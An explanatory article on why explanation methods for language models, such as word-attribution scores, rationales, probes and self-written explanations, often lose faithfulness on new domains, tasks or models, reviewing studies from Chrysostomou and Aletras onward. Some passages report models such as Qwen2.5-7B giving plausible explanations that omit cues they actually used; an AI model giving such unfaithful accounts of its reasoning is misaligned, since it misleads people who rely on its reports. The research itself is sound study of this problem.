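# Why explanation methods for language models often fail outside the domain they were built for, and what naming their audience can do about it

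## Explanation methods for language models, and what it means for one to generalise

A language model computes its output from millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at those numbers why the model gave a particular answer. Explanation methods are procedures for finding out how a model works in general or why it gave one output. Researchers usually develop and test a method on the same kind of text, but the people who later use it may apply it to quite different text.

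Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained a classifier on Yelp restaurant reviews to tell praise from complaint, then ran it on a sentence about a film: "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior". A method that scores each word's importance to the prediction put most of the weight on "behavior". With two classifiers trained on film reviews, the same method put the weight on "funny". Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest that behaviour matters more in restaurant reviews than in film reviews.

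Suppose an editor at a film site receives the restaurant classifier along with its highlighted words. The classifier may have relied on "behavior", as it learned to do from complaints about service, in which case the highlight is an accurate warning. Or it may have used "funny", and the scoring method, which nobody had checked on film reviews, highlighted the wrong word. The editor sees the same highlight in both cases. Restaurant reviews and film reviews are different domains, meaning bodies of text with their own subject, style and source, and film reviews are out-of-domain for this classifier.

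### The main families of method

The highlighting in this example is a form of feature attribution, which takes a text and the model's prediction and gives each word or token a score (a token is a word or word fragment that the model handles as one unit). *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024), a survey of the field, describes several ways to compute the scores. The simplest is to remove or mask a word and measure how much the prediction changes. Gradient methods use the model's internals to calculate how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each word's numerical representation. LIME and SHAP, two popular tools, fit a simple model that imitates the original around a single input, and take the scores from the simple model.

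Select-then-predict models build the explanation into the prediction. One part of the model picks out some of the words, called the rationale, and another part predicts from those words alone, so that a text goes in and a rationale comes out together with the answer. The predicting part cannot have used a word outside the rationale, because it never received one. Why the selecting part chose those words is still unexplained, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, advise readers to treat "inherent interpretability" as a claim that needs checking like any other. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text.)

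Probes work on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Bürger and colleagues, who ran true and false statements through the small open model Llama-3-8B and trained a simple classifier on the resulting activations to tell the two apart. The classifier was correct 94% of the time on a test set of unambiguous statements. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point to earlier work in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require.

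Other researchers study the model's parts directly. They run many texts through it, record which ones make a given neuron (a single unit of the network) respond, and use these to describe what the neuron stands for. Concepts do not always correspond to single neurons, so many researchers now train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses the activations in terms of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Features are often easier to interpret than neurons, although Hu and colleagues note that the same activations can be divided up in other ways. Circuit analysis studies several components together. The researcher switches components off or overwrites their activations, observes how the output changes, and identifies a set of components that is supposed to carry out some computation, such as identifying the indirect object of a clause.

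Self-written explanations require no access to the model's internals. A user asks the model to explain its answer, or to reason step by step before answering, and it does so in ordinary text. Calderon and Reichart describe this as the de facto method for explaining large language models, despite the field's doubts about whether such text reflects what the model did.

Attribution scores, rationales and self-written explanations are normally local, meaning that each concerns a single output. Probes and accounts of neurons or circuits are global, because they describe behaviour over a range of inputs. In Calderon and Reichart's example, a physician asking about one patient's prediction wants a local explanation, and a scientist looking for a broader pattern wants a global one. The distinction also affects what is supposed to generalise. A global claim covers some range of inputs, stated or not,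 and new data can fall outside it. A local explanation covers only one output, so its user hopes instead that the method that produced it will also be reliable on other texts.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model relied on, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers must test these properties separately and not use human judges to test faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

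In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) show that a plausible explanation can cite evidence the model did not need for its answer. They gave the multilingual model Qwen2.5-7B a Hindi sentence meaning that it was raining, so a woman took an umbrella and left the house. They asked it to decide whether it follows that she used an umbrella because of the rain, quote the words that supported its decision, and write a short explanation. When told to explain in English, the model answered that it does follow, quoted only the words for "it was raining", and wrote that the rain directly supported the conclusion. When the researchers masked the quoted words and ran the model again, its answer stayed the same.

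When the explanation was in Hindi, the model also quoted the words about taking the umbrella, and masking both phrases did change its answer. The comparison is a little uneven because masking two phrases removes more of the sentence than masking one. Tests of this kind also assume that each word contributes independently, but a model with two sufficient cues could use both and still give the same answer when either is masked. The safest reading is that the English explanation left out a cue that could produce the model's answer by itself.

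An Arabic example from the same study shows the opposite. The model was checking the claim that Cairo is the capital of Egypt, and its explanation quoted only the phrase "its capital is Cairo". The human annotation also included the remark that Egypt is a country in North Africa, so the overlap between the two was only 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests a poor explanation. Yet masking the short phrase changed the model's verdict, as one would expect if the model had relied on it.

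Faithfulness and plausibility can also rise together. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit an input to change their own prediction. Larger models succeeded more often, and their edits overlapped more with the words people had marked as important. But plausibility depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots its flaw.

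### Why accuracy does not track faithfulness

A model's accuracy on new text does not show that its explanations there are sound. Here *f(x)* is the model's prediction on a text *x*, *y* is the correct answer, and *x′* is the same text with the explanation's cited words masked. Accuracy is the share of texts for which *f(x) = y*. The masking test in the umbrella example, averaged over many texts, gives the share for which *f(x′) ≠ f(x)*. This second measure does not use *y*, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it should not, because people need to understand a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones.

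So a model might switch to a different cue on new text and keep answering correctly, while the explanation method still points to the old cue. A model might also rely on a bad cue and make many mistakes, while the explanations correctly identify that cue.

Both kinds of divergence appear in Chrysostomou and Aletras's results. Their classifier trained on film reviews from the site IMDB did as well on Yelp reviews as on IMDB reviews, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy out of 100) of 91.0 and 91.1. But when they tested whether the highlighted words alone were enough to preserve the prediction, their best attribution method's lead over randomly chosen words shrank from 0.23 to 0.13. For the Yelp classifier, that lead grew from 0.09 to 0.16 on IMDB reviews, even though its F1 score fell from 96.9 to 88.6. Two pairs of datasets cannot establish a general pattern, but they show that measuring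 accuracy does not replace measuring faithfulness.

Banerjee and colleagues found a similar split without changing the input. On the inference task in Hindi, asking Qwen for explanations in English instead of Hindi barely affected its accuracy, which went from 0.811 to 0.806, but the share of answers that changed after masking dropped from 0.719 to 0.461.

### Three questions behind "does it generalise?"

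Saying that an explanation method generalises may mean that its explanations stay faithful on new text. Only tests on that text can show this, and they require running the model again with the highlighted words masked, or with only those words kept, and comparing the effect with that of randomly chosen words. For explanations the model writes itself, researchers can check whether they help an outsider predict what the model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that they do, improving prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points across the models tested.

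Whether an explanation method generalises will usually be a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a method could be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for some question-answering task. Tests of faithfulness that remove or mask words also have limits. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that large language models may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word has been removed, drawing on what they learned in training. They also warn that masked text can be unnatural enough to cause odd behaviour, such as a refusal.

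A separate question is whether the meaning researchers assign to an internal component holds on other data. They might find a neuron, or a direction (a weighted combination of activations), that responds to a concept in one dataset, and name it after that concept. To test the name, they need data they didn't use to choose it. On that data, they observe whether the component still responds to the concept and to nothing else, and they intervene on the component to see whether the model's behaviour changes as they would expect from the name.

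In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal, where a model declines a harmful request, to show what each kind of evidence supports. If the activations at some layer differ between requests the model refuses and requests it answers, this shows only that an observer can read refusal from that layer. If replacing those activations makes the model refuse more often, they influence refusal under the conditions of the test, but not necessarily under a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's refusals. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) warns of an "illusion of understanding" when researchers validate an explanation only on the kind of data that produced it.

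People may also be asking whether a method is useful in another field. It may not be, even when every explanation it gives is faithful. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, which a map of active pixels does not show. The evidence has to come from the people concerned and show whether they make better decisions with the explanation than without it, and whether they do anything differently because of it.

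Usefulness does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, trust the right answers more, and perform better at their task, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

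Researchers sometimes use "generalise" for a result that carries over from one model to another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, found that components that attend to the preceding token emerged at similar points in training across small Pythia models, though their positions within the models varied more. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, gave one model's written reasoning to other models. On a set of medical calculations, agreement between the models' answers rose from 25% to as much as 66%, though some of that agreement was on wrong answers. In both studies the model changes, but the film editor uses the same model as the restaurant reviewers on different text, so evidence that an explanation carries over between models would not help much.

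### Stakeholders

An explanation's usefulness depends on who uses it and what for. A stakeholder is a person or group that an explanation is for, or that must act on it, such as a developer looking for a fault, a doctor weighing a diagnosis, or a regulator checking for discrimination. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, complained that machine-learning researchers kept invoking doctors' demands when few had asked doctors what they wanted. Calderon and Reichart propose that researchers state at the start who a method's stakeholders are and what need it serves. Orgad and colleagues put "identify your audience" second on their checklist for interpretability research, before any testing.

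## Word-importance explanations on text from another domain

The restaurant classifier that put its weight on "behavior" in a film review comes from Chrysostomou and Aletras, who ran the first direct test of whether word-importance explanations stay faithful in a new domain. They report that earlier researchers had compared models' written explanations with human ones, which tests plausibility, and found that the resemblance weakens on new kinds of text. Chrysostomou and Aletras expected faithfulness to fall in a new domain too, as accuracy does.

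### Six sets of reviews and five ways of scoring words

The experiment used six sets of reviews in two groups. The first group consists of SST (single sentences from film reviews, about 17 tokens long), IMDB (whole film reviews, about 240 tokens) and Yelp (restaurant reviews, about 150 tokens). The model must classify these as positive or negative. The second group consists of Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments, which the model must classify as negative, neutral or positive. Each group contains two related sets and a more distant one, so some changes of domain are larger than others.

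Chrysostomou and Aletras further trained BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters, on each of six review sets separately. They tested each model on unseen reviews from its own set and on reviews from the other two sets in its group, for a total of twelve out-of-domain pairs. They repeated the training five times from different random starting points. F1 was usually lower out of domain. For example, the SST model dropped from 90.1 on SST to 84.3 on IMDB, and the pantry model from 70.2 on pantry reviews to 59.5 on digital music.

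They then scored the words of each review with five attribution methods. The simplest uses BERT's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every other token, and treats a large weight as a sign of importance. Scaled attention multiplies each weight by its gradient (the prediction's sensitivity to that weight), so a token with a large weight but little effect gets a low score. InputXGrad multiplies the numbers that represent a token by the gradient of the prediction with respect to those numbers. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from an all-zero input to the real text. DeepLift compares each neuron's activation on the text with its activation on an all-zero input and attributes the difference to the words. Chrysostomou and Aletras also assigned importance at random as a sixth method.

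### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Let *p(x)* be the model's confidence in its prediction on the full text *x*. The rationale *R* is the set of top-scoring words, *p(R)* is the confidence in the same prediction when the model receives only those words, *p(x∖R)* is the confidence when it receives everything else, and *p(∅)* is the confidence on an empty input. Sufficiency measures how well the rationale alone preserves the prediction:

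*Suff(R)* = 1 − max(0, *p(x)* − *p(R)*)

*NormSuff(R)* = (*Suff(R)* − *Suff(∅)*) / (1 − *Suff(∅)*)

Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction weakens without the rationale:

*Comp(R)* = max(0, *p(x)* − *p(x∖R)*)

*NormComp(R)* = *Comp(R)* / (1 − *Suff(∅)*)

For both normalised scores, higher is better. Suppose a model is 0.95 confident that a review is positive. Its confidence is 0.80 with the rationale alone, 0.60 without the rationale, and 0.50 on empty input. Then *Suff(R)* = 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 and *Suff(∅)* = 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, so normalised sufficiency is 0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67. Comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 before normalisation and 0.35 / 0.45 = 0.78 after.

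The 0.45 in both fractions is how much the model's confidence rises when it is given the whole text instead of an empty input. The rationale alone produces two thirds of that rise, and removing the rationale from the text eliminates a little over three quarters of it. Chrysostomou and Aletras calculated both scores with the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens as the rationale and reported the average.

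The denominator and the max in the formulas both matter when the text changes. If the model were only 0.60 confident in the full text, the text would add just 0.10, and with a denominator that small, a change of 0.05 in *p(R)* would move the score by half its range. A model that is less confident on unfamiliar reviews can therefore produce less stable scores there. The max cuts off negative differences, so a rationale that makes the model more confident than the full text does counts as fully sufficient.

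In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested rationales, the words people had marked as reasons. They kept the negative differences, which occur when a model is more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text. In one SST sentence, the words "the greatest family-oriented" made a model more confident of positive sentiment than the whole sentence did. For ModernBERT, one of their four models, rationales alone raised confidence on average across the tasks. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency reflects the effect of the surrounding words as well as the content of the rationale. Reviews from another site put different text around the important words, and that alone can change sufficiency.

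### Scores that rise on unfamiliar text

Many of the scores went up out-of-domain. The model trained on Yelp shows the pattern in its comprehensiveness scores:

| Test reviews | Random | DeepLift | DeepLift's lead | Scaled attention | Scaled attention's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (own domain) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| SST | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| IMDB | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.15 |

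DeepLift's lead over random highlights is 0.04 in all three rows. Its score is higher on film reviews than on the restaurant reviews the model knows, but the score for random highlights rose by the same amounts, and random highlights carry no information about the model on any text. The increase is therefore not evidence that DeepLift's explanations are more faithful on film reviews.

Random comprehensiveness was higher out-of-domain than in the model's own domain in ten of the twelve pairs, and random sufficiency was lower in eight. Both would follow if predictions on unfamiliar text were more sensitive to losing words, whichever words were removed. Text length probably also contributes, since 2% of a typical SST sentence is less than one token while 2% of a typical IMDB review is about five. Whatever the cause, the change does not reflect the quality of the highlights. Chrysostomou and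 Aletras therefore recommend using an attribution method out-of-domain only if it scores above random there, and they treat a larger margin as a sign of greater faithfulness.

Several methods fail this test by scoring no higher than random highlights. For the model trained on musical instrument reviews and run on pantry reviews, random highlights had a comprehensiveness of 0.27. InputXGrad matched that, while DeepLift scored 0.25 and plain attention scored 0.22.

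Such failures also occur within a single domain. DeepLift scored 0.15 on pantry reviews for the model trained on pantry reviews, against 0.20 for random. Excluding scaled attention, the other four methods tied with random or fell below it in 6 of 48 in-domain comparisons and 18 of 96 out-of-domain ones, a modest increase. Every score strictly below random came from the Amazon datasets, which are very lopsided. About 94% of the digital-music training reviews, for example, are positive. A model trained on such data may lean towards "positive" even without any text. The text would then add little confidence, making the normalised scores unstable.

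Scaled attention beat random on both averaged scores in every pair, in-domain and out-of-domain. It fell below random only once, at the shortest rationale length, where the Yelp model's sufficiency on SST sentences was 0.46 against 0.47 for random. Scaled attention's lead over random did not consistently shrink out of domain. For both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the lead was larger than in the model's own domain in six out-of-domain pairs, smaller in five and unchanged in one. The study therefore did not find the expected general loss of faithfulness for its best method. But the size of the lead varied by pair, so someone who had measured it on one domain would still need to measure it on another.

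Even the size of a lead is hard to compare across domains, because a random baseline sets only the low end of the scale. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) looks for the high end, and illustrates the problem with two imaginary models that each add up four inputs, all equal to 1. The first model weights the inputs 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second weights them 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. In such simple models, the weights are the correct explanation. Removing the inputs one by one, most important first, lowers the first model's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second gets a better comprehensiveness score because its model relies on fewer inputs.

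Real classifiers differ in the same way. On one dataset, Edin and colleagues found that the highest score any ordering of the words could reach averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, and the limits also vary from text to text. They list Chrysostomou and Aletras's study among eleven whose comparisons may be misleading for this reason. The objection applies to a claim like "the lead held steady at 0.04", since 0.04 is a larger share of the possible range on some texts than on others. It is a weaker objection to the finding that attention did worse than random on pantry reviews, because both scores come from the same model and texts. Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text, which they find by searching through word orderings.

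### Models that select words before predicting

Chrysostomou and Aletras also tested two select-then-predict models to see how accurate each remains when it can use only the part of the text it selected.

HardKuma trains its word selector and its predictor together. It is named after the Kumaraswamy distribution, from which it samples word choices during training so that ordinary gradient methods can adjust the selection. FRESH instead trains a BERT model on full texts, uses an attribution method to pick out the words most important to that model, and then trains a second BERT model on those words alone. It selects a fixed share of each text, which is 2% for IMDB, 10% for Yelp and 20% for the other datasets.

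HardKuma's F1 was not significantly different from that of a comparable model trained on full text in 9 of the 12 out-of-domain pairs. The same was true of FRESH in 5 of the 12 pairs with its best attributions (scaled attention or DeepLift). Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that such models can work out-of-domain without performing significantly worse.

When each average comes from only five runs, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two models perform equally well. The SST-trained HardKuma scored 65.7 on IMDB and its full-text counterpart scored 71.9, but this 6.2-point gap was not significant because HardKuma's scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15.1 points. A 95% interval for the difference runs from HardKuma being about 25 points worse to about 13 points better. For the IMDB-trained model on SST, the gap was only 3.9 points, but it was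 significant because the scores varied little between runs.

To support a claim that performance is equal, researchers would have to name the largest loss they could accept and show that the data rule out a larger one. HardKuma's results come closest to meeting this standard on the six Amazon pairs, where the gaps are at most 1.6 points in either direction and the standard deviations are small.

The comparison also depends on the reference model. HardKuma's full-text counterpart is an LSTM, an older type of network, which scored only 41.0 on Yelp after training on IMDB. Yelp's test set is evenly split between two classes, so random guessing would score about 50. HardKuma scored 47.2 and counts as a success because its score was not significantly different from that of the LSTM, which had itself failed. FRESH with scaled attention scored 87.8 on the same pair and counts as a failure because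 the full-text BERT scored 91.0. The totals of 9 and 5 therefore do not show that HardKuma transfers better. FRESH with scaled attention scored higher than HardKuma in eleven of the twelve pairs, the exception being the Yelp-trained model on SST, where FRESH scored 59.3 and HardKuma 72.4.

HardKuma also carried over the length of its selections from the training domain. Trained on Yelp, it kept 7.4% of each Yelp review, or about 11 tokens, and roughly the same number of tokens from the much longer IMDB reviews. It kept 14.1% of each SST sentence, or two or three tokens, while HardKuma trained on SST itself kept 56.8%. The short rationales result from training on restaurant reviews, so a reader would be wrong to conclude from them that few words mattered. Selection length is not always stable even for one training set. Across the five SST runs, the standard deviation of the share kept was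 26 percentage points.

Faithfulness scores don't reliably predict which attribution method will make a good FRESH model. Chrysostomou and Aletras ranked the attribution methods by each score and by FRESH's F1 and compared the rankings. For sufficiency, the correlation ranged from 0.97 for the SST model in its own domain to −0.67 for the Yelp model on SST. Few of the correlations were significant, which is unsurprising with only five methods in each, but the spread alone is enough to rule out relying on the scores. For the Yelp model on SST, scaled attention had the best sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the five methods but produced the worst FRESH model.

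### Which words the models highlighted

Chrysostomou and Aletras observe that the words highlighted in their examples are mostly ones that occur in the domain on which the model trained. In the pantry review "Delicious and at a good price. would recommend", scaled attention highlighted "delicious" for the model trained on pantry reviews, but "good" and "would recommend" for the models trained on digital music and instruments. In "Work great and sound good", written about an instrument, the two music models put more weight on "sound good", while the pantry model concentrated on "Work great".

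These examples are a few chosen sentences. As with "behavior" in the film review, a highlight that looks odd may still correctly show which words the model relied on, since the pantry model had little chance to learn that "sound good" is praise. Similar highlights for all three models would therefore not be evidence that the explanations are faithful.

Chrysostomou and Aletras took two models trained on different domains, ran both on the same texts and counted how many of the top-ranked tokens they shared. On SST sentences, with the top 10% of tokens as the rationale, the SST-trained and Yelp-trained models shared 19% of these tokens when ranked by scaled attention and 56% when ranked by integrated gradients. Random selections shared 11%. Integrated gradients and InputXGrad had high agreement and produced the weakest FRESH models in most pairs. Scaled attention and DeepLift had low agreement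 and produced the strongest.

Chrysostomou and Aletras had expected the opposite, and they conclude that low agreement is a sign of less reliance on misleading patterns in the training data. A simpler possible explanation for similar rankings is that the method mostly picks up what both models inherited from the same BERT, and little of what they learned afterwards. The figures are consistent with both explanations, but they do show that consistent highlights are poor evidence that a method has transferred well.

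### Training models to score better

A year later, *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) reused the six datasets, the five attribution methods and the random baseline to test a training procedure called REGEX. Its premise is that unstable models cause some unfaithful explanations. REGEX penalises a model whose output changes sharply when its input changes slightly. It also masks the words that integrated gradients ranks lowest and trains the model's attention to match the integrated-gradients scores, both with and without those words.

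Li and colleagues report better faithfulness under most in-domain and out-of-domain conditions, and many of the increases are large. For the pantry model on instrument reviews, the sufficiency of integrated gradients rose from 0.20 to 0.50 after the new training, but that of random highlights rose from 0.17 to 0.55. Integrated gradients therefore went from slightly better than random to slightly worse. Plain attention, on the same pair, went from 0.13 above random to 0.02 below.

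The reason is probably that REGEX teaches a model to give steady answers when words are missing. Such a model stays confident on almost any fragment, so almost any fragment looks sufficient. But some of the improvement remains when scores are compared with the random baseline. DeepLift's sufficiency on the same pair rose from 0.15, just below random, to 0.82, which is 0.27 above it. FRESH also did better with the words chosen by scaled attention. On the Yelp-to-SST pair, where it had done badly, its F1 rose from 59.3 to 82.0, but with plain attention F1 fell from 69.8 to 58.1. REGEX seems to have helped scaled attention and DeepLift a good deal and the other methods much less.

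Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show how much a model's treatment of incomplete text can change the scores. They added a detector to a film-review classifier that recognises when the input is only a rationale or a text with its rationale removed. The system gives the classifier's usual answer for a complete review, full confidence for a rationale, and no confidence for the remainder. The comprehensiveness score for attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the classifier's F1 and the highlights for complete reviews did not change. With a detector built for random highlights, their score rose from 0.01 to 0.65, far higher than any real method had scored on the unmodified classifier. No honest developer would build this, but training that changes how a model reacts to fragments can have a milder effect of the same kind. A fair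 comparison therefore needs random highlights scored on the retrained model, as Li and colleagues provide.

A different approach is to train a model to use the words that people consider important, in the hope that those words matter in every domain. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained classifiers on SST sentences with an extra penalty whenever the model's attention differed from the words people had marked as important. They then tested the classifiers on film reviews from three other sources and on Yelp. Average F1 improved on all four, for instance from 91.0 to 93.1 on Movies, a set of longer film reviews.

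Ferreira and colleagues found little sign that the classifiers had learned to rely on better words. According to the attention scores used in training, the chance that a human-marked word outranked an unmarked one on SST rose from 36% to 79%. Other attribution methods applied to the same classifiers showed much less change. One went from 59% to 65%, and another stayed at 58%. Training had changed the top layer, where the penalty applied, but left the layers below working much as before. When the researchers forced agreement with the human markings using a method that covers all layers, the other methods did shift towards the human-marked words, but F1 fell from 91.2 to 89.2 on IMDB and from 94.4 to 92.4 on Yelp.

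So a classifier can transfer better without relying more on the words that people would choose, and an attribution method can highlight such words even when the classifier does not particularly rely on them. Ferreira and colleagues trained each classifier fifteen times, which let them see that much of the average improvement came from fewer bad runs. On Movies, the ordinary classifier's standard deviation between runs was 4.4 points, which is another reason to be cautious about averages over five runs.

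Kamp and colleagues tried a related kind of training on texts with and without an argument, then tested the models on new topics. Human-marked words helped BERT on those topics, but the results were inconsistent across tasks and types of model. High sufficiency did not predict which rationales would help.

### Larger models

BERT is tiny by current standards, and nobody seems to have directly repeated the 2022 design, with training on one domain and testing on others, on today's large models. In the nearest equivalent, *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, on SST, IMDB, news topics and a task about whether one sentence follows from another. For 500 texts from each set, they took the top 20% of tokens by attention or by a gradient method and compared them with 50 random selections of the same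 size. The resulting win rate is the share of random selections that the explanation beats, and chance would give 50%.

When Basu and Chakraborty deleted the remaining words, the win rate was below 50% in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method. Fourteen of the 18 involved the gradient method, which often gave the highest rank to function words at the start of a sentence. In one example, it picked out "a" and "movie", while attention picked out "gorgeous" and "seductive". Some of the 18 were only just below 50%, and the count depends on how words were removed. For one Llama model on the sentence-pair task, attention had a win rate of 86% when the other words were deleted and 43% when they were replaced with words from other texts.

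The results also vary between datasets for the same model. Attention had a win rate of 85% for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model on IMDB but 49% on news topics. For Qwen, its win rate was 68% on SST and 95% on IMDB, although both sets consist of film reviews, so the length of the text may matter as much as its subject. Unlike BERT, the models in this study did not have to learn the task from one of the datasets, so none of the four sets is clearly in-domain or out-of-domain. A faithfulness result for one dataset is therefore a poor guide to results on another, but these figures do not show how much of the variation comes from a change of domain.

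The case for a random baseline, at least, is as strong for large models as for BERT. Basu and Chakraborty also tested steps in the written reasoning of ten models, some much larger than BERT, on six tasks, using both the usual comprehensiveness score and a comparison with random selections. The two measures led to different verdicts in 44% of cases, and in nearly all of those the usual score was the favourable one. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama on SST, comprehensiveness was a seemingly excellent 0.86, but the chosen steps beat only about a fifth of the random selections.

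A large model's skill at the task affects the scores too. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) measured how often a model changes its answer when the words in its rationale are masked. On two datasets where the models were initially poor at the task, masking changed fewer than 5% of answers, whether the rationale came from an attribution method or from asking the model. After further training on the task, masking randomly chosen words changed 27% of answers in one case, up from 0.33%. A very low score on unfamiliar text may therefore mean that the model barely responds to the text, in which case no choice of words could score well.

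For a model that follows instructions, the wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of dataset. Basu and Chakraborty gave GPT-2 the same SST sentences with five different prompts, and the win rate for attention ranged from 43% to 73%.

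## Faithfulness when the task or the time period changes

Chrysostomou and Aletras changed the source of the reviews but kept the task, sentiment classification, the same. Someone choosing an explanation method often has to rely on a published comparison that differs more from their own case. It may concern sentiment when their model checks facts, or it may use texts years older than the ones their model will process.

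### Three tasks and three kinds of model

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, varied the task and the kind of model. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The other two were to judge the sentiment of tweets, which averaged about 20 tokens, and of film reviews, which averaged 835. For each task, they trained BERT and two older types of network, a CNN and an LSTM.

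Atanasova and colleagues compared three gradient methods with occlusion, which blanks out one word at a time; Shapley sampling, which averages a word's effect over random combinations of the other words; and LIME. A gradient method produces many numbers for each token, and the researchers combined these into one score in two ways, using either the average or the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squares). They therefore had nine variants in all.

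Gradient variants came first or second in all nine combinations, but this ranking is based on an average of five properties. One of them, agreement with the words people had marked, tests plausibility, so the consistent ranking does not by itself show that faithfulness carries over from task to task.

The results for faithfulness alone were less stable. Atanasova and colleagues masked the top-scoring 10% of tokens, then 20%, and so on, and calculated the area under the curve of the model's performance. A low area means performance dropped early, as it should if the method has found the important words. For BERT on sentence pairs, the best variant scored 37.1, compared with 56.1 for random scores. On tweets, the figures were 37.0 and 56.5. On film reviews, they were 49.1 and 49.3, and the other eight variants did worse than random.

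The film-review figures are noisy because the test set had only 199 reviews and the best variant's standard deviation across training runs was 9 points. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that the reviews' length caused the weaker results. Gradient methods with the L2 norm led on all three tasks, so a ranking would not show that their lead over random was large on two tasks and close to zero on the third.

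Below the top places, the order changed between tasks. For the LSTM, LIME's average over the five properties was a middling 0.76 out of 1 on sentence pairs. On film reviews it was 0.23, the lowest of all the variants and below the 0.34 for random scores. The way of combining the gradient numbers also mattered more than the choice of gradient method. For BERT on sentence pairs, InputXGrad averaged 0.80 with the L2 norm and 0.36 without it, while the three L2 variants were within 0.02 of each other. Recommending InputXGrad without mentioning the L2 norm would therefore leave out an important detail.

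### Planting the right answer

Masking tests have no correct explanation to compare with, because nobody knows which words a classifier trained on real text relied on. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by planting the correct explanation themselves.

The researchers invented tokens that never occur in real text, such as "#0" and "#1", and inserted them into copies of real training texts. The planted token alone determined each copy's label. They added enough copies to make the training set 20% larger, trained models on the mixture, and tested them on texts that all contained the shortcut. These models scored at least 99.7%, so they had learned the shortcut. Models trained only on the original texts scored 50% on the same test, no better than guessing, so nothing else in those texts revealed the label. A faithful explanation method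 must therefore rank the planted tokens highest.

Real shortcuts often involve more than one word. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that BERT classifiers largely ignored the rest of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", in which the "3" means nothing by itself. So they also planted two-token shortcuts. In one kind, "#0" or "#1" determined the label only if another special token was also present. In another, the order of "#0" and "#1" determined the label.

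Their main score, precision, is the share of planted tokens among the top-ranked tokens, using the top one for a one-token shortcut and the top two for a two-token shortcut. The table compares two methods on SST, IMDB and Wikipedia comments that the model classified as toxic or not. "Two" refers to the shortcut that needs another token to be present.

| Method and model | SST, one | SST, two | IMDB, one | IMDB, two | Toxicity, one | Toxicity, two |
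|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InputXGrad, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| InputXGrad, BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Gradient with L2 norm, LSTM | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Gradient with L2 norm, BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

InputXGrad scored perfectly on three datasets when tested on an LSTM with one-token shortcuts. A developer who ran only those tests would not have known that it scored 0.35 on IMDB when the shortcut had two tokens, or that it did poorly with BERT. The L2 gradient method was excellent for BERT but unreliable for the LSTM. A precision near 0.5 on a two-token shortcut can mean that the method ranked one token high and the other far down. For the LSTM on toxic comments, a reader would have had to go 26 tokens down the ranking, on average, to find both.

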